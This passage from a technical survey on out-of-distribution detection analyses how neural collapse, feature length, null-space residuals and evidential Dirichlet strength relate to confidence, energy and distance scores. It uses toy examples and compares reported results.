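A network trained on feature angles can still produce feature lengths that help detect OOD inputs. *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss* (Noh, Jeong and Lee, 2023) replaces the logits in the loss with cosines but includes the feature norm in the detection score. A loss that depends only on cosines doesn't directly reward longer features for familiar inputs, so any difference in length between ID and OOD inputs must arise indirectly, from how the earlier layers respond to them.

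## Neural collapse and the part of the features that logits ignore

In the Gaussian model, distances and logits match for one set of weights, Σ⁻¹μ_k. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce those weights. But if it runs long enough, the features and weights of many classifiers settle into a regular pattern called neural collapse, which links distance and confidence more simply.

### Four regularities of long training

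Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers long after training error reached zero. They trained 480 models, using three kinds of network, seven datasets and a range of learning rates, and found four regularities in the last hidden layer. The centred class mean is the class mean minus μ_G, the average of all training features.

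| Property | What happens during training | Measure that approaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | The features of each class gather at the class mean | Trace of Σ_W Σ_B⁺, divided by K |
| NC2 | The centred class means become equally long, with equal angles between them | Relative spread of their lengths, and deviation of their cosines from −1/(K − 1) |
| NC3 | The weight vectors become proportional to the centred class means | Difference between the two matrices after rescaling both to the same size |
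| NC4 | The largest logit picks the class with the nearest mean | Share of inputs on which the two rules disagree |

Here Σ_W is the covariance within classes, the same matrix as Σ in the Mahalanobis score, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around μ_G. The first measure compares the variation within classes (noise) with the variation between class means (signal). It uses the pseudo-inverse Σ_B⁺ because the K class means vary in at most K − 1 directions, so Σ_B usually has no ordinary inverse.

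The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. Two centred means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart. These are the largest angles that all pairs can have at once. The toy classifier, with means and weights at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), has the last three properties but not NC1, since its classes are still spread out.

### Distance, length and the largest logit

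Suppose μ_G has the value zero, every class mean has length r, and the weights are w_k = aμ_k for some positive a. Set the biases to zero as well. (Equal biases would shift every logit by the same amount and leave the rankings below unchanged.) The squared distance from h to the mean of class k is then

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h‖² + r² − 2μ_k·h = ‖h‖² + r² − (2/a)z_k.

The class with the largest logit has the nearest mean, so NC4 follows from the other assumptions. This is why *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) leaves NC4 out of its eight measures of collapse. For the nearest mean,

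squared distance = ‖h‖² + r² − (2/a) × maximum logit.

Among inputs whose features have the same length, a larger maximum logit always means a smaller distance, so the maximum logit and the negative distance are rank equivalent. If the lengths differ, ‖h‖² can change the order. In the toy classifier, a is 1 and r is 2. Without biases, A and C both have a maximum logit of 4, but their squared distances are 4 + 4 − 8 = 0 and 20 + 4 − 8 = 16.

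The derivation needs only NC3, class means of equal length, and equal biases. It doesn't use the equal angles or the tight clusters, so the result could hold for a network whose classes are still quite spread out. The result has the same form as the Gaussian relation, with ‖h‖² in place of Q. But NC3 alone doesn't give a network the Gaussian model's weights. When the class means form a simplex, Σ⁻¹μ_k is proportional to μ_k for every class only if the within-class variance is the same in all the directions that the means span.

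Collapsed ID features have equal lengths, as *BootOOD* (2025) notes. None of the four properties covers OOD features, which training never includes. In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) measured ID and OOD features on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The average centred length, relative to the ID training features, was 0.84 for near-OOD features and 0.76 for far-OOD features. The largest cosine with a class mean averaged 0.96 for the training images, 0.72 for near OOD and 0.70 for far OOD.

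As a rough illustration, we can treat the near-OOD averages as a single input and set r and a to 1. The maximum logit is then 0.84 × 0.72 = 0.60, and the squared distance is 0.50. With the same cosine but a feature length of 1, the logit would be 0.72 and the squared distance 0.56. As in Müller and Hein's experiment, the shorter vector lowers both values, which helps the confidence score and hurts the distance score.

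Collapse also affects the energy and nearest-neighbour scores. If the classes are equally common, the centred class means sum to zero, and by NC3 so do the weights, which is the condition for the softmax probabilities alone to determine the energy, up to a constant. If every training feature sits exactly on its class mean and each class has at least k training images, the k nearest training examples to an input all lie on the nearest mean. After centred features are rescaled to length one, their squared distance from the input is 2 − 2c, where c is the largest cosine, so the nearest-neighbour score is rank equivalent to the largest cosine.

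### Inverting a covariance that shrinks to zero

The distance in this derivation is Euclidean. The Mahalanobis score uses the inverse of Σ_W, and NC1 drives Σ_W to zero. This causes problems when the variance shrinks faster in some directions than in others. Uniform shrinkage would be harmless because it would scale every squared distance equally. But if the within-class variance is 0.01 in one direction and 0.000001 in another, a deviation of 0.1 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 10,000 in the second. The second direction then dominates the score, even though its variance is harder to estimate accurately.

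In the limit, Σ_W has no inverse, and the ranking depends on what replaces it. One option is to add a small constant to every variance. Once this constant is much larger than the variances, the score is essentially a multiple of squared Euclidean distance, and the relation to the maximum logit applies again. Another option is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions with no variance, so a deviation in such a direction adds nothing to the distance, even though no training feature deviated from its class mean along it.

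Real networks stop short of this limit, sometimes far short. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the original experiments the within-class variance was about a ten-thousandth of the between-class variance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but exceeded it on ImageNet. Collapse on the training set may also not extend to new images, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This matters for detection because the ID inputs a detector scores in use are new images. Some networks also have too few feature dimensions to form the full simplex. The 1,000 ImageNet classes require 999 dimensions, and *MahaVar* notes that ViT-B, a widely used vision transformer, has only 768.

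### Detectors that use the collapsed geometry

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, combined NC1 and NC3. If features gather at their class means and the weights line up with those means, then h − μ_G approaches a positive multiple of w_c, where c is the predicted class. They measure how closely an input follows this pattern with

pScore = cos(w_c, h − μ_G) · ‖w_c‖ = w_c·(h − μ_G) / ‖h − μ_G‖.

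For centred features without biases, this is the maximum logit divided by the feature length. Their complete detector, NCI, then brings length back as a separate term:

NCI = pScore + α‖h‖₁,

where they choose α using images of random noise. Their reason for including length is that a simplex takes up space. Training has to push ID features away from the origin to form it, while nothing pushes OOD features outward. The second part is a conjecture about inputs that training never includes, though ID features were indeed longer than SVHN features on the CIFAR-10 classifier they examined.

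After 50 epochs, long before full collapse, NCI reached an AUROC of 94.44% against SVHN, compared with 91.27% for the MSP. Liu and Qin claim that NCI is consistent across benchmarks, not that it is the best on every one. The nearest-neighbour score does well on CIFAR-10 but poorly on ImageNet, and energy does the reverse. NCI combines clustering with length to do well on both.

A second detector by Liu and Qin, fDBD, measures the distance from the feature vector to the decision boundaries. The distance to the boundary between classes k and j is the gap between their logits divided by ‖w_k − w_j‖, which is the same for every pair of classes in a simplex. The distance to the nearest boundary is therefore proportional to the gap between the two largest logits. The average distance to the predicted class's boundaries with all other classes is instead a multiple of the maximum logit, because the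 logits sum to zero. Under full collapse, either distance is a confidence score.

Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, proposed a fifth property: as training proceeds, the average OOD feature becomes orthogonal to every ID class mean. They observed this trend on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. Their score is the fraction of a feature's length that lies in the ID subspace,

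NECO = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖,

where P projects onto the leading principal directions of the training features. They report state-of-the-art results for ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and for vision transformers on ImageNet.

But the orthogonality of an average is weak evidence about individual inputs. If OOD features were spread evenly over the ID class means, their average would be close to μ_G, even though each feature would look ID. In Abrahao's measurements on an ordinary ResNet-18, near-OOD features had about 95% of their length in the ID subspace, compared with 98% for ID features. These OOD features are far from orthogonal to the subspace, but even a small gap can separate the two groups if it is consistent enough.

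*EPA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the angle between the feature and the subspace. NECO is the cosine of this angle, so if both use the same origin and subspace, NECO and the negated angle rank inputs identically. Neither score depends on where in the subspace the feature lies. A feature halfway between two classes can have an angle of zero, so *EPA* adds the softmax entropy, which is high when the class is unclear.

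Averaged over three ImageNet classifiers and four OOD datasets, the angle alone had an AUROC of 90.9%, the entropy alone 82.5% and the combination 92.7%. Measuring the angle from μ_G instead of from the point where the logits are zero lowered the combined AUROC to 90.4%, about as much as leaving out the entropy did.

*MahaVar* adds the variance of the class distances to the Mahalanobis++ score, because an ID input is close to one class mean and much farther from the others, whereas the distances of an OOD input vary less. Its theoretical argument assumes that the class means form a simplex, but it allows incomplete collapse, since each ID feature need only lie within a fixed radius of its own class mean. This radius must be less than half the distance between two class means.

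If the class means form an exact simplex and the distances are Euclidean, this variance has a simple formula. The squared distances from h differ only through the terms −2μ_k·h. These average to zero over the classes, and the squares of the products μ_k·h add up to r²‖Ph‖²K/(K − 1), where P now projects onto the span of the class means. Hence

variance of the squared distances = 4r²‖Ph‖² / (K − 1).

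In this idealised case, the variance doesn't depend on the direction of Ph. A feature on a class mean has the same variance as an equally long one midway between two classes, so the variance doesn't measure how clearly one class stands out. *MahaVar* computes its distances from unit-length features, so if μ_G is also at the origin, ‖Ph‖ is the NECO score and the variance term is rank equivalent to NECO.

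Real features have uneven covariance and an imperfect simplex, so the two scores can differ in practice. *MahaVar* reports the best average results among the detectors it tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It also reports that the variance separated ID from OOD inputs less well on ViT-B, and attributes this to the missing dimensions.

### A shift that no logit registers

Point B is long in a direction that the classifier uses, but point C = (2, 4) is longer than A only because of a vertical shift of (0, 4), which changes neither logit. Every confidence score would stay the same even if the shift were a thousand times larger.

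The shift (0, 4) is the residual of C. In general, the residual is the part of h in the null space of the weights, the set of vectors v for which w_k·v = 0 for every class k. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features but only ten weight vectors, which span at most ten dimensions, so at least 502 dimensions have no effect on its logits. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at least 1,048 of 2,048 dimensions have no effect. ViT-B has fewer features than ImageNet has classes, so its residual may always be zero.

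Do distance detectors benefit from directions like these? Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted that Lee and colleagues had explained the success of their score correctly. A softmax classifier tends to spread the features of each class outward from the origin in a different direction, so the classes are unlikely to share a covariance. They wrote the squared distance as a sum over principal directions,

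D = y_1²/λ_1 + … + y_d²/λ_d,

where y_i is the deviation from the mean in direction i and λ_i is the variance there. They then left out some of the terms. The table shows their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. The last column is for a distance that fits a single Gaussian to all features and ignores the classes.

| Principal directions | Classification accuracy | AUROC, distance to nearest class mean | AUROC, single Gaussian |
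|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| 1 to 9 | 94.1% | 88.09% | – |
| 10 to 512 | 20.5% | 94.05% | 93.94% |

The first nine directions are enough to classify images, and OOD detection works with only the other 503. The middle column uses slightly different directions from the other two because Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean before computing them, so the single Gaussian is the cleaner comparison. With the same 503 directions, the single Gaussian detects OOD inputs about as well as the full distance does, while a classifier gets only 20.5% of images right. Guessing would get 10%, so these directions are of little use for classification but don't form an exact null space.

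If distance and confidence use different information, combining them should improve detection. Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this with a CIFAR-100 network on LSUN scenes not used to tune the detector. The single-Gaussian distance alone had an AUROC of 71.6%, and ODIN, a refined version of softmax confidence, had 66.3%. The combination had 84.5%.

House numbers and scenes are far from the training classes. Ren and colleagues found that the low-variance directions only obscured the difference between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a near-OOD pair, so whether these directions help depends on the kind of OOD input.

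### Adding the residual to a confidence score

In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) also found that different scores suit different kinds of data, using BiT, a large ImageNet classifier. A score based only on the angle to the null space reached an AUROC of 95.5% on textures, higher than the confidence scores. Scores of this kind did worse on iNaturalist, whose plants and animals require finer distinctions between classes. Wang and colleagues point out that a residual contains no information about which class an input resembles.

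The detector turns the residual, which is the part of the feature vector h outside the leading principal directions of the training features, into an extra logit. This virtual logit is αρ, where ρ is the length of the residual and α is chosen so that αρ and the maximum logit have the same average over training images. The OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra class.

A strictly increasing function turns that probability into the virtual logit minus the negative energy. With the sign reversed so that higher means more like the training data, ViM is rank equivalent to

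negative energy − αρ.

The density score of the Gaussian model also subtracts a length from the energy, but there it is half the squared length in every direction. ViM subtracts only the length outside the main subspace. In the toy example, with the horizontal axis as the main subspace, α is about 2.5:

| Point | Negative energy | Length of residual | pScore | NECO | ViM, as negative energy − αρ |
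|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B = (6, 0) | 10.0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1 | 10.0 |
| C = (2, 4) | 2.0 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | −8.2 |
| D = (0, 0) | −1.3 | 0 | – | – | −1.3 |

All three detectors distinguish C from A, but none penalises B. D has length zero, so the two angle-based scores are undefined for it. On BiT, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.91% over four OOD datasets, compared with 86.62% for the best alternative. ViM takes its subspace from the training features, not from the weights. It can therefore work on networks like ViT-B, but the logits may depend on part of what it treats as residual.

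CORE, the detector of Yang and colleagues, uses a different split. For the predicted class c, they separate h into

h∥ = (h·w_c / ‖w_c‖²) w_c and h⊥ = h − h∥.

h⊥ has no effect on the logit of class c but can affect the other logits, so they are only partly right to call it the part that the classifier discards. Take two classes with weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) and a feature vector (3, 1). The logits are 6 and 2, so the classifier predicts the first class and h⊥ is (0, 1). The second logit comes entirely from h⊥. In the toy classifier, h⊥ and the residual coincide because the two weight vectors are opposites. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, h⊥ can vary in 2,047 dimensions, nearly twice as many as the null space may have.

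CORE measures the direction of h⊥, while ViM measures only the length of its residual. Yang and colleagues estimate the average direction of h⊥ for each class from as few as 13 training images, compute the cosine between that direction and the h⊥ of a new input, and add the standardised cosine to the standardised energy. ID inputs tend to match the average direction of their class more closely than OOD inputs that the network assigns to that class. The signal exists only because collapse is incomplete. If centred features equalled their class means, and those means lay along the weight directions, h⊥ would be zero and have no direction.

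The geometry doesn't support Yang and colleagues' argument that the two parts of CORE fail almost independently because h∥ and h⊥ are orthogonal, and that neural collapse strengthens this separation. With ten classes in a simplex, more than 99% of the length of every other weight vector lies in the directions of h⊥, so h⊥ affects the other logits and therefore the energy. The correlation between the two scores was 0.30 to 0.40, which is low enough for combining them to be useful. CORE had an average AUROC of 84.9% over five combinations of network and ID dataset, compared with 83.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 80.6% for energy, and ranked first in three of the five.

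### Pushing outliers into the null space

On Abrahao's CIFAR-10 network, the residual, which is the part of the centred features outside the ID subspace, had an average length of 0.96 for ID training images, 1.24 for near-OOD images and 1.37 for far-OOD images. The OOD features were shorter overall but had longer residuals. A method called PFS tries to exaggerate this difference during training by moving the features of training outliers into the null space of the weights. An input whose features lie entirely in the null space has the same logits as a zero feature vector, so its class probabilities should be close to uniform.

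In Abrahao's reimplementation, the MSP then reached an AUROC of 93.75% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, but the nearest-neighbour score fell to 14.38%, far worse than guessing. For CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 87.86% and 19.84%.

Abrahao explains the failure with a theorem. If an ID feature of length r_ID lies in the span of the weights and an OOD feature of length r_OOD lies in the null space, the two are orthogonal, and by Pythagoras their distance is

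√(r_ID² + r_OOD²),

whatever the class. The distances from an OOD input to the different classes therefore carry no information. But this can't explain an AUROC of 14%. The distance is never less than r_ID, while in a collapsed network a new ID image should lie very close to training images of its class, so the nearest-neighbour score should separate the two almost perfectly. Abrahao acknowledges that the outcome also depends on how tightly the ID features cluster. For the score to do worse than guessing, OOD features must usually have closer neighbours than ID features, and the theorem gives no reason for that.

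GEODE, Abrahao's training method, shortens the features of synthetic outliers without moving them into the null space, and shortens them less if they point towards a class mean. On CIFAR-10, this raised the near-OOD AUROC of negative energy from 87.6% to 92.3% and lowered that of the nearest-neighbour score from 90.6% to 89.0%. Abrahao describes the small loss in the nearest-neighbour score as a deliberate trade-off.

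### Does collapse help detection?

Tight ID clusters should make detection easier, because any feature away from the class means then stands out. But the same layers process OOD inputs, and if they also squeeze OOD features towards the class means, or into the few directions that matter for classification, they remove the evidence that detectors need. The four properties of neural collapse don't determine whether this happens.

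Two papers give opposite accounts of what an early experiment by Haas, Yolland and Rabus found. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite them for the finding that collapsed networks detect OOD inputs better, and add that rescaling features to unit length speeds up the collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites them for the finding that features close to collapse harm detection and that rescaling partly repairs the damage. The title of Haas, Yolland and Rabus's paper links neural collapse to "improved" detection, which fits the first account better.

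Two works from 2026 argue that neural collapse hurts OOD detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) claims that collapse concentrates the variance of the features in the directions that separate the classes, so detectors miss OOD images with simple geometric structure.

To test the effect of tighter clusters, Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, an additional loss that pulls each feature towards its class mean. CenterLoss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5 and accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC over three OOD datasets fell from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray suggests that OOD features may have less room to stand out between the clusters, and that the covariance matrix may become hard to invert.

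The second cause fits the algebra of shrinking variances, but the evidence that CenterLoss is harmful is thin. Ray compared the two versions on a single random seed. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, a spread about twice the reported effect, although the version without it scored slightly above the best of the five. The final score also came from a small network that Ray had trained on SVHN images and random noise, the same kinds of data as two of the three test sets. On the third, a selection of CIFAR-100 classes, the AUROC was 89.6% with CenterLoss and 90.8% without. CenterLoss also uses a separate loss term to pull the features together, whereas neural collapse arises from long training with the ordinary loss, so the two may affect OOD features differently.

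## Evidential scores as energy or density scores

Like the scores compared so far, evidential scores depend on features or logits. Evidential detectors use the strength S of a Dirichlet distribution. S behaves like a confidence score if the network computes the distribution's parameters from the logits, and like a distance score if it computes them from a density over the features.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

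A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to every possible vector of class probabilities (π_1, …, π_K), proportional to

π_1^(α_1 − 1) · … · π_K^(α_K − 1).

The mean of π_k is p_k = α_k/S, and its variance is p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1).

The strength is meant to distinguish inputs whose classes overlap from unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) calls the first kind "known unknowns" and the second "unknown unknowns". A known unknown should get Dirichlet parameters such as (100, 100), which give each class probability a standard deviation of 0.035, while an unknown unknown should get parameters such as (1, 1), which give a standard deviation of 0.29.

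An AUROC can test only whether S is usually higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, because it depends only on how S ranks the inputs. Showing that S also measures how much the model has learned about an input requires other evidence, such as whether S grows with the amount of training data.

### Log strength is negative energy

Prior Networks, the method of Malinin and Gales, set α_k = exp(z_k). It follows that

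log S = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) = negative energy.

This holds for every network and input, without assumptions about the features. Elflein used it to link Dirichlet models with energy-based models. This relationship also means that S has the same weakness as the energy in an ordinary classifier, where the training loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits.

The simplest rule of Sensoy and colleagues is instead α_k = ReLU(z_k) + 1, with K/S as the uncertainty. The toy points then have these values:

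| Point | S with α_k = exp(z_k) | log S | S with α_k = ReLU(z_k) + 1 | Uncertainty K/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 7.39 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B = (6, 0) | 22,026 | 10.00 | 12 | 0.17 |
| C = (2, 4) | 7.39 | 2.00 | 4 | 0.5 |
| D = (0, 0) | 0.27 | −1.31 | 2 | 1 |

Hardly any training data lie near B or C, but C looks like a typical input because it has the same strength as A, and B appears to have the most support of all. With exponentiated logits, D has a strength below 2, the value for a flat Dirichlet distribution over two classes. D's density is highest where one class or the other is almost certain.

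Both formulas rank the four points in the same order, but they can rank other inputs differently. Suppose that, with ten classes, one input has two logits of 5 and eight of 0, and another has one logit of 8 and nine of 0. The first input has the higher strength under the ReLU rule, 20 against 18, but the second has the higher negative energy, 8.0 against 5.7. The ReLU rule also gives every input without a positive logit the same strength, K.

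If α_k = exp(z_k) + 1, however, then S = exp(−E) + K, where E is the energy, so S and negative energy give the same ranking of inputs. Adding 1 to each exp(z_k) changes the class probabilities but not the ranking by S.

### One training objective under several names

Evidential methods differ more in their justifications than in their training losses, according to Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* For a training image of class y, a Prior Network has a target Dirichlet with parameter 1 + ν for class y and 1 for every other class, where ν is a large number chosen in advance. The density of this target is proportional to π_y^ν. A later version of the method minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's own Dirichlet f to the target, which equals

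ν · (average of −log π_y under f) − (entropy of f) + constant.

Dividing the loss by ν gives the average of −log π_y minus λ times the entropy of f, where λ = 1/ν. This is the loss of Posterior Networks, which Charpentier and colleagues justified with a general rule for updating beliefs. The negative entropy of f equals its divergence from the flat Dirichlet up to a constant, so this is also, up to a constant, the loss of Belief Matching, which is justified by variational inference. All three losses have the same minimizer.

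Some images are ambiguous, so let η_k be the true probability of class k for a given input. Averaging the loss over the possible labels replaces π_y^ν in the target with

π_1^(νη_1) · … · π_K^(νη_K).

The ideal output is therefore a Dirichlet with parameters α_k = 1 + νη_k. Since the probabilities η_k sum to one,

S = K + ν

for every in-distribution input. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, S is 10,010 whether the image is clear or ambiguous, and whether the training set has a thousand images or a million. The sample size doesn't appear in the loss target, so more data can only bring the network closer to the same fixed strength.

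The strength of f for an ambiguous input depends on the direction of the divergence. The original Prior Network used the divergence from the target to f, which makes f approximate a mixture of the targets for the different labels. For a perfectly ambiguous input with two classes and ν = 100, the mixture has one peak near each extreme, and the single Dirichlet that fits it best has a strength of only about 0.4. The later version gives the parameters (51, 51) and a strength of 102. An OOD input with a flat target has a strength of 2, so in the original version an ambiguous ID input can look even less familiar than an OOD input.

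The squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues fits the framework less well. Shen and colleagues include it by assuming a Gaussian distribution for the labels, but then the optimum has no closed form. They also write its regulariser as a penalty on all the evidence, whereas the original excludes evidence for the true class. With the original regulariser, adding evidence for the true class of an unambiguous image always lowers the loss, so there is no finite ideal strength.

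### The match with energy training

Prior Networks also train on outliers, with the flat Dirichlet as their target. The combined optimum follows in the same way as before. If q is the probability that a training input is ID, counting outliers with their weight in the loss, the ideal parameters are 1 + νqη_k and

S = K + νq.

The ideal strength increases linearly with q, so it is rank equivalent to the output of a binary discriminator. So is the ideal negative energy after the margin training of Liu and colleagues. Shen and colleagues match the two methods term by term:

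| | Energy training with margins | Evidential training with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Negative energy | log S |
| Class probabilities | Softmax of the logits | α_k/S |
| Energy target for ID inputs | Below m_in | About −log ν |
| Energy target for outliers | Above m_out | −log K |

With ten classes and ν = 10,000, the energy targets are about −9.2 and −2.3. (Shen and colleagues describe the margins as positive, which contradicts their formula.) The match isn't exact, because energy training stops penalising an input once it is beyond its margin, while evidential training penalises strengths that are too high as well as too low.

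The mean hardly changes with q. In this example, lowering q from 1 to 0.5 cuts S from 10,010 to 5,010, but if the largest true class probability is 0.9, the largest mean probability stays at about 0.90. A detector therefore has to use S rather than the mean to benefit from this training.

A different design computes the score from the mean itself. In *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025) trained an evidential classifier with only two classes, ID and OOD, to find unknown objects in street scenes. They pasted objects from other datasets into the training images as outliers. Their score is the ratio of the two mean probabilities, α_OOD/α_ID, where α = exp(output) + 1.

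The added 1 keeps this ratio close to 1 when there is little evidence for either class. With outputs of −3 for OOD and −6 for ID, an ordinary classifier gives a ratio of e³, or about 20, while the evidential ratio is 1.05. Strength affects this score only through the mean. Hölle and colleagues report an average false positive rate of 2.5% over five benchmarks, the lowest among the methods they compared, and consistently better results than with an ordinary likelihood-ratio classifier.

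Many evidential methods train without outliers. Their loss determines S on the training distribution but not elsewhere, just as the cross-entropy loss doesn't determine the energy elsewhere. If such a method detects OOD inputs well, this must be partly due to how the network generalises, because the loss doesn't require S to be low on them.

Two experiments by Shen and colleagues support the comparison with energy training. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, they varied λ from 0.1 to 0.0001 and found that smaller values generally improved detection. A smaller λ means a larger ν, and so a wider gap between the ID strength and K. They also replaced the divergence with a squared error between log α_k and the log of its target, which needs no Dirichlet distribution, and detection was about as good as before.

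### Evidence from a density

Charpentier and colleagues objected that parameters computed directly from network outputs can take arbitrary values on unseen data. Their Posterior Networks compute them from a density instead:

α_k = 1 + N_k · p(h | k),

where N_k is the number of training examples of class k. A normalising flow, which reshapes a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps, estimates the density p(h | k) of each class in a low-dimensional feature space. With N training examples in all, adding up the parameters gives

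S = K + N · p(h).

The strength is therefore rank equivalent to the density of the features. If the classes were Gaussian with a shared covariance, it would rank inputs exactly as GEM does. With 500 training examples per class and the toy Gaussians, the strengths are:

| Point | S from logits, α_k = exp(z_k) | S from class densities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.39 | 81.6 |
| B | 22,026 | 2.03 |
| C | 7.39 | 2.03 |
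| D | 0.27 | 23.5 |

B and C now have almost no evidence beyond the initial 1 per class, and D has a good deal. This ranks them in the same order as the distance scores, with B and C practically tied. Natural Posterior Networks, a later version, use one density for all classes and divide the evidence between the classes according to a classifier's probabilities. The strength still depends only on the density.

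Training can cancel the effect of the factor N_k, which should supply the missing sample size by doubling the evidence when the number of examples doubles. Posterior Networks still train with a loss whose ideal strength is K + ν. The encoder, which produces the features, can spread them out, which lowers the density until the evidence matches that target.

A density score can also fail to detect OOD inputs even if the flow estimates the density well. Shen and colleagues trained a Posterior Network with two-dimensional features so they could plot them. The strength was low away from the training features, as intended. But the OOD images had features in the same region as the ID images, so no density or distance in that feature space could have separated them.

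Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, combined logits and density. They dropped the added 1 because it can distort the mean. With three classes and evidence (1, 0, 0), for example, the mean probabilities are only 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their method, DAEDL, uses

α_k = exp(s · z_k),

where s is the log density of the features under a Gaussian mixture, rescaled so that the training data lie between 0 and 1 and cut off outside that range. The mean is then a softmax with temperature 1/s. Far from the data, s is 0, every parameter is 1, and the class probabilities are uniform.

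The toy example shows a weakness in this formula. Suppose the log densities of the training data range from A's value to 6 units below it. The strengths are then 7.39 for A, 2 for B and C, and 0.42 for D. Low density lowers the strengths of B and C as intended. D is closer to the training data but has a lower strength than either, because its logits are negative. Scaling towards zero reduces the strength only if the logits are positive on the whole. The regulariser encourages this by moving the parameters of wrong classes towards 1, and so their logits towards 0, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

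### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

Shen and colleagues compared several evidential methods on the same type of network, using house numbers, clothing images, Tiny ImageNet and corrupted CIFAR-10 images as the OOD sets for CIFAR-10. They measured uncertainty by mutual information and differential entropy. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean minus the average entropy of probability vectors drawn from the Dirichlet. If all the parameters are large, it is close to (K − 1)/(2S), so it depends almost only on the strength S. Differential entropy measures how spread out the Dirichlet is. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four sets, from five training runs.

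| Method | Source of the parameters | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief Matching | Network outputs | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Sensoy and colleagues' method | Network outputs | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Prior Network, later version | Network outputs, trained with outliers | 76.0% | 79.8% |
| Posterior Network | One density per class | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Natural Posterior Network | One density for all classes | 20.0% | 63.0% |

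Neither densities nor outliers gave an advantage here. The Prior Network and the Natural Posterior Network did worse than the other methods, although Shen and colleagues conclude that the methods perform comparably whatever extra technique they use. The choice of measure can also matter a lot, because the Natural Posterior Network did far worse than guessing when scored by mutual information but better than guessing when scored by differential entropy.

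The Prior Network's result is surprising because it was trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, and its strength would ideally rank inputs in the same order as a discriminator's score. Shen and colleagues trace the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each training batch. Removing it improved detection. So a favourable optimum doesn't help much if the network can't get close to it.

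Yoon and Kim report results with strength as the score, using AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, with ID inputs as the positive class. AUPR depends on the proportion of ID to OOD inputs, so only numbers in the same column are comparable:

| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, original version | 43.2% | 61.5% |
| Prior Network, later version | 49.4% | 54.7% |
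| Posterior Network | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Sensoy and colleagues' method | 79.1% | 84.2% |
| DAEDL | 85.5% | 88.2% |

The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. The Prior Networks in this comparison were trained with only uniform noise as outliers, so their scores reflect the choice of outliers more than the method.

The density was also not the main source of DAEDL's improvement. Yoon and Kim used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances between inputs. With spectral normalisation and exponentiated logits but no density, the AUPR on house numbers was 84.6%. Adding the density raised it by 1.0 point, which is about the variation between runs. Without spectral normalisation, the density added 4.6 points, so density and spectral normalisation seem largely interchangeable.

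The largest mean probability detected OOD inputs about as well as the strength did. For DAEDL, their AUPRs were 85.50% and 85.54%, respectively, on house numbers, and 88.16% and 88.19% on CIFAR-100. This may be because the two scores are rank equivalent when only one class has evidence. If that class has e units of evidence, the strength is e + K and the largest mean probability is (e + 1)/(e + K), both of which increase with e. The strength adds information only when the evidence is divided between classes, and most CIFAR-10 images clearly belong to one class.

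Evidential training can also do worse than the simplest baseline, the MSP of an ordinary classifier. On the most severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the largest mean probability from Sensoy and colleagues' method had an AUPR of 70.2%, compared with 75.0% for the MSP and 77.7% for DAEDL.

### Does strength measure ignorance?

According to Shen and colleagues, Bengs and colleagues proposed two requirements in 2022: uncertainty due to lack of knowledge should shrink as the training set grows, and with infinite data the distribution over class probabilities should narrow to a single vector. Without a regulariser, the ideal distribution is a single vector even with very little data, while too strong a regulariser prevents it from ever becoming one. They also argued that too weak a regulariser violates the first requirement.

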